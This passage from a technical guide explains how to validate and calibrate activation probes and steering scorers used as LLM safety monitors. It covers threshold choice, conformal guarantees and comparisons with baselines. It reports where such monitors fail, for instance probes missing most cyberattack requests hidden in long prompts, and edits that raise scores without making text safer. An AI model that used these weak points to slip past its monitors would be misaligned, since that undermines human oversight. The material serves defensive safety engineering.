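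The last of these checks uses data unlike the training data, and many scorers fail it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One linear probe missed 14 per cent of short attacks but 99 per cent of attacks placed inside very long prompts. A more flexible probe missed 10 per cent of the short attacks and 88 per cent of those in long prompts. Even a modest change in the data can hurt performance. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), standard probes trained on one set of mathematics problems had an AUROC of only 0.63 on another.

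Changes in software and hardware matter less. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested 768 probes under different batch sizes and numerical precisions and found them stable. But two to nine times as many individual verdicts changed as the change in overall accuracy suggested, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. A developer who moves a scorer to a new server should therefore compare its individual verdicts before and after the move.

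### Edit, regenerate and judge

A scorer can pass all these checks and still give a useless direction. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that, across several architectures and model sizes, probes could detect hallucinations but steering along their directions corrected none of them. A survey of earlier work in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) mentions "anti-steerable" concepts, for which the edit has the opposite of the intended effect.

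Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared how well different directions detect and steer in three models. The directions ranged from a probe that accounts for the spread within each class to the plain difference in means. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But for truthfulness, the best probe shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. These were fixed linear directions, so the results may not apply to a nonlinear scorer, whose gradient varies between activations.

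Accuracy still matters up to a point. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed directions linked to a model abandoning its answer. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 changed nothing, even though the first had passed a test of statistical significance. Removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced how often the model abandoned its answer by 4.8 percentage points. Three results are too few to set a minimum score, but they show that beating chance is not enough.

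To test the direction itself, the developer takes unfinished responses to a few hundred prompts, edits one activation in each and lets the model finish without further edits. A judge compares these continuations with unedited ones from the same positions. Several continuations per position reduce the noise from sampling. The developer repeats this at several edit strengths and plots the change in judged quality against the change in score.

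A rising line means the scorer gives a useful direction. A flat line means the edits raise the score without improving the text, and a falling line means they make the text worse. The line often rises and then falls. If a gain of 1 point in score improves judged quality by 0.4, a gain of 2 improves it by 0.5, and a gain of 4 lowers it by 0.3, then the scorer is useful only for short edits.

The next run should edit every new token, as the finished program will. If single edits help but editing every token does harm, the direction is probably sound at first, and the harm comes from the edits' strength building up or from steered text of a kind the scorer was not trained on.

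The judge should not be the model that supplied the scorer's training labels or rewards, since it would miss the same faults in the edited text as the scorer. In *Pref-CTRL*, the margin loss alone raised Vicuna-7B's average reward on HH-RLHF, but all three outside judges gave its answers lower win rates. Outside judges can also share biases, such as favouring long answers, so people should check a sample of the verdicts.

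This test also needs a random direction as a control, because any large enough push changes the text. Sadeghi and Becker used trivia questions to test steering towards "unknown", which should make a model decline to answer instead of answering wrongly. On questions where the models had been wrong and inconsistent, steering along the difference in means made them decline 18 to 44 percentage points more often, compared with 1 to 9 points for random directions. They matched the directions by side effect, measured as the average change in next-token probabilities on neutral sentences, so that neither could do better just by disturbing the model more.

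### Choose the threshold by counting errors

Once the developer has a direction that works, they can choose the threshold ε. They should count misses and false alarms by whole response, because a single low score is enough to trigger an edit. An unsafe response is a miss if its lowest score is at or above ε, and a safe response is a false alarm if its lowest score is below ε.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled responses, of which 50 are unsafe, and is considering two thresholds. With the lenient one, the system misses 20 per cent of unsafe responses and edits 2 per cent of safe ones. With the strict one, it misses 6 per cent and edits 10 per cent.

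| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses missed | 10 | 3 |
| Unsafe responses edited | 40 | 47 |
| Safe responses edited | 19 | 95 |
| Share of edited responses that are unsafe | 68% | 33% |

The strict threshold catches seven more unsafe responses than the lenient one but raises 76 more false alarms. It is the better choice if a miss is more than about 11 times (76/7) as bad as a false alarm. If each miss counts as 20 false alarms, the weighted errors total 219 for the lenient threshold and 155 for the strict one. If each miss counts as five, the totals are 69 and 110.

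This calculation assumes that real traffic contains the same share of unsafe responses as the labelled data. Labelled sets often contain a far larger share, because researchers collect them by attacking the model. If only five responses in 1,000 are unsafe and the error rates stay the same, the strict threshold catches 0.7 more of them on average and causes about 80 more false alarms. A miss would then have to be about 114 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the strict threshold.

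The calculation also assumes that every edit works. If edits fix only half of the unsafe responses they are applied to, the seven extra catches prevent only 3.5 unsafe responses, and the break-even ratio in the original example doubles to about 22. The results of the direction test give a rough estimate of the share fixed. They also show how much a false alarm harms a safe response by triggering an unnecessary edit.

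Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds in a similar way, by minimising a weighted average of error rates. They gave misses a weight of 5, false alarms on ordinary harmless requests a weight of 50, and false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks a weight of 2. Ordinary false alarms got the most weight because real attacks are rare. With weights of 5 and 50, the lenient threshold in the example is much better, with a total of 5 × 20 + 50 × 2 = 200, compared with 5 × 6 + 50 × 10 = 530 for the other. A steering program could reasonably give false alarms less weight, since a mild edit may leave a harmless answer almost unchanged.

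Fifty unsafe responses are also too few for a precise estimate. With three misses in 50, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 17 per cent. Labelling more unsafe responses would improve the choice of threshold more than comparing closely spaced thresholds on the same 50.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration turns a small labelled set into a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. It makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the scorer. To limit misses to a share α of unsafe responses, the developer takes m labelled unsafe responses, sorts their lowest scores from low to high, and sets ε just above the score in position

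k = (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With m = 50 and α = 0.1, k is 46. Four of the 50 unsafe responses score above the 46th and would be missed. The 50 scores divide the number line into 51 gaps, and a new unsafe response's score is equally likely to fall into any of them. Five of the gaps lie above the 46th score, so the chance of a miss is 5/51, or 9.8 per cent. This is an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set of 50 can give a threshold with a higher chance of a miss.

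The same guarantee holds for a poor scorer, but meeting it requires rejecting more safe responses. The number of unsafe responses limits how small α can be. With 50 unsafe responses and α = 0.01, the formula gives position 51, which does not exist. The developer would need at least 99 unsafe responses for this α.

The guarantee assumes that the new response and the calibration responses are exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same source, so any order of them is equally likely. This assumption is reasonable for deciding when to make the first edit, because all the text up to that point is unsteered. The threshold in the example therefore ensures that at least 90 per cent of the responses that would otherwise have been unsafe get an edit.

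Calibrating the threshold ε does not ensure that edited activations are safe. A program that moves every low-scoring activation up to ε makes all of them pass the check, including those that still lead to unsafe text. The miss rate among edited activations that remain unsafe is therefore 100 per cent. The choice of α does not change this, because the threshold was calibrated on natural scores rather than scores raised by the program.

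Standard corrections don't solve this problem. Conformal methods can correct for a known difference between the calibration data and new data by giving more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new ones. But edited activations may lie where unsteered ones never occur, so there may be no such examples to reweight. The threshold also helps determine which activations the program edits, so changing it changes the data it is applied to. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes a similar complication in text generation, where the setting being calibrated shifts the distribution.

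A better approach is to calibrate on the effects of steering. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) does this for robots, which it steers with language instead of activation edits. Each calibration case records whether steering improved or worsened the robot's performance. The same formula then sets a threshold on a learned score for expected improvement, so that when steering would do harm, the program allows it with a probability of at most α. This method is untested for activation edits.

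Once the threshold and strength are fixed, the developer can also do a simpler check by running the complete program on fresh prompts and having the responses judged. If none of 300 steered responses is unsafe, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of unsafe responses to prompts of that kind is below 1 per cent. Any later change to the scorer, threshold or strength requires a new test.

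### Sweep the strength

The next step is to try a range of strengths on the prompts reserved for choosing settings and to stop where judged quality peaks, even if the score is still rising. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) tried strengths from 0.25 to 3 on a validation set before testing the method on other benchmarks. Testing on separate data matters because the best result in a sweep is partly luck and will usually look worse on new prompts. For the same reason, the weakest strength whose result is within one standard error of the best is a safer choice than the peak.

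An average rating can hide how many responses a strong edit breaks. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that responses near the useful range of strengths tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed. An average of 30 out of 100 could therefore come from a mixture of good answers and nonsense. Plotting the share of broken responses alongside the average shows when this happens.

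For RE-Control, Kong and colleagues used a weaker rule, choosing the settings with the highest sum of coherence, diversity and average reward. Unsteered Vicuna-7B scored 0.57, 0.82 and 5.89 on these measures, so a rise of 1.4 in reward would make up for losing all coherence and diversity. The balance between the measures also depends on the reward model's arbitrary units, and the reward is the quantity that the scorer learned to raise.

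The Falcon-7B results show how the sum can be misleading. Controlled decoding has a total of 5.62 and RE-Control 4.83, so the rule would select controlled decoding, although GPT-4 preferred RE-Control's answers. A better rule would maximise an outside judge's rating and set separate minimum levels for coherence and for accuracy on unrelated tasks, so that a gain in one measure could not make up for a collapse in another.

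The choice of ε depends on the edit strength, because stronger edits fix more unsafe responses but do more harm after a false alarm. After the sweep, the developer should recalculate the threshold with the new figures.

### Compare it with simpler methods

The final comparison uses the prompts set aside at the start and covers at least the unsteered model, a fixed vector such as the difference in means, and the learned scorer. Comparing against the unsteered model shows whether the method helps at all, and comparing against the fixed vector shows whether the learned scorer adds anything. The fixed vector should have its own strength sweep, and the two steering methods should be compared at settings that reduce performance on harmless prompts equally. Otherwise, the result may only show which method had the better settings.

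The third alternative uses the scorer only as a detector. When the score falls below ε, the program adds a fixed vector, refuses, or passes the response to a larger model. If this works as well as following the gradient, the scorer is useful for detecting problems but its gradient adds nothing, and a refusal is easier to predict than an edit. Tran and colleagues found that BarrierSteer's correction worked better than fixed edits.

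There is good evidence that passing uncertain cases to a larger model helps detect harm. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds, accepting the probe's verdict when its score was very high or very low and sending the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination sent on about 8 per cent of cases and had a lower error rate than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. A developer could compare this approach directly with steering by having the larger model rewrite the responses it judges unsafe.

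### Remedies and their limits

The right remedy depends on which test the scorer fails. Some remedies are supported by good evidence from related problems, but few have been tried on the kind of scorer that RE-Control uses.

**Editing only below the threshold** has the most direct support. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a repair that acted only when a probe's prediction differed from the model's output raised accuracy on all eight models tested. Sadeghi and Becker steered only the questions that their probe flagged, and compared this with steering every question at a strength that lost as many correct answers. On the inconsistent wrong answers, selective steering increased admissions of ignorance by 29, 25 and 17 points in the three models, while steering every question increased them by 25, 12 and 15. But selective steering met their preset standard in only one model, and in another, a simple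 measure of the model's uncertainty worked better than the probe as a trigger. Selective editing leaves responses above the threshold unchanged, but it does not improve the direction of the remaining edits.

**Limits on edit size** reduce damage to the model's other abilities. At the same rate of steering success, Nguyen and colleagues' method of minimising side effects kept accuracy on other tasks up to 20 per cent higher than a fixed vector, but generation took 0.9 to 4 per cent longer. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) uses the greatest steering strength that keeps the change in next-token probabilities below a set limit. Either method could limit the size of a scorer's edits, but wouldn't correct an edit made in the wrong direction.

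**Safety margins** on ε are untested in BarrierSteer. Because a margin lengthens every correction, it should wait until the direction test has succeeded.

**Ensembles** combine several scorers trained from different random starting points. The program could use the lowest of their scores, or edit only when their gradients roughly agree. Gradients that point in very different directions are an easily computed warning that the training data did not determine which way to steer. Ensembles are untested for steering. BarrierSteer's 14 merged barriers come closest, but each covers a different kind of harm, so they add coverage but don't provide a check on each other's errors. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 starting points but kept only the best one, which typically lowered the error rate by just 0.3 percentage points. An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for scoring,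 and its members will all repeat any mistake that comes from their shared labels.

**Retraining on edited activations** is the remedy that best suits steered text. The developer steers with the current scorer, records the edited activations, has the finished responses judged, and adds the activations and judgements to the training data. No published test of RE-Control has done this. In related work on long prompts, Kramár and colleagues cut the share of missed attacks from 88 per cent to about 1 per cent by training on such prompts, at 22 times the training cost. Steering is harder because a retrained scorer has new gradients, so it moves activations to new places. The developer therefore needs to repeat the direction test after each round, and can stop when judged quality no longer improves.
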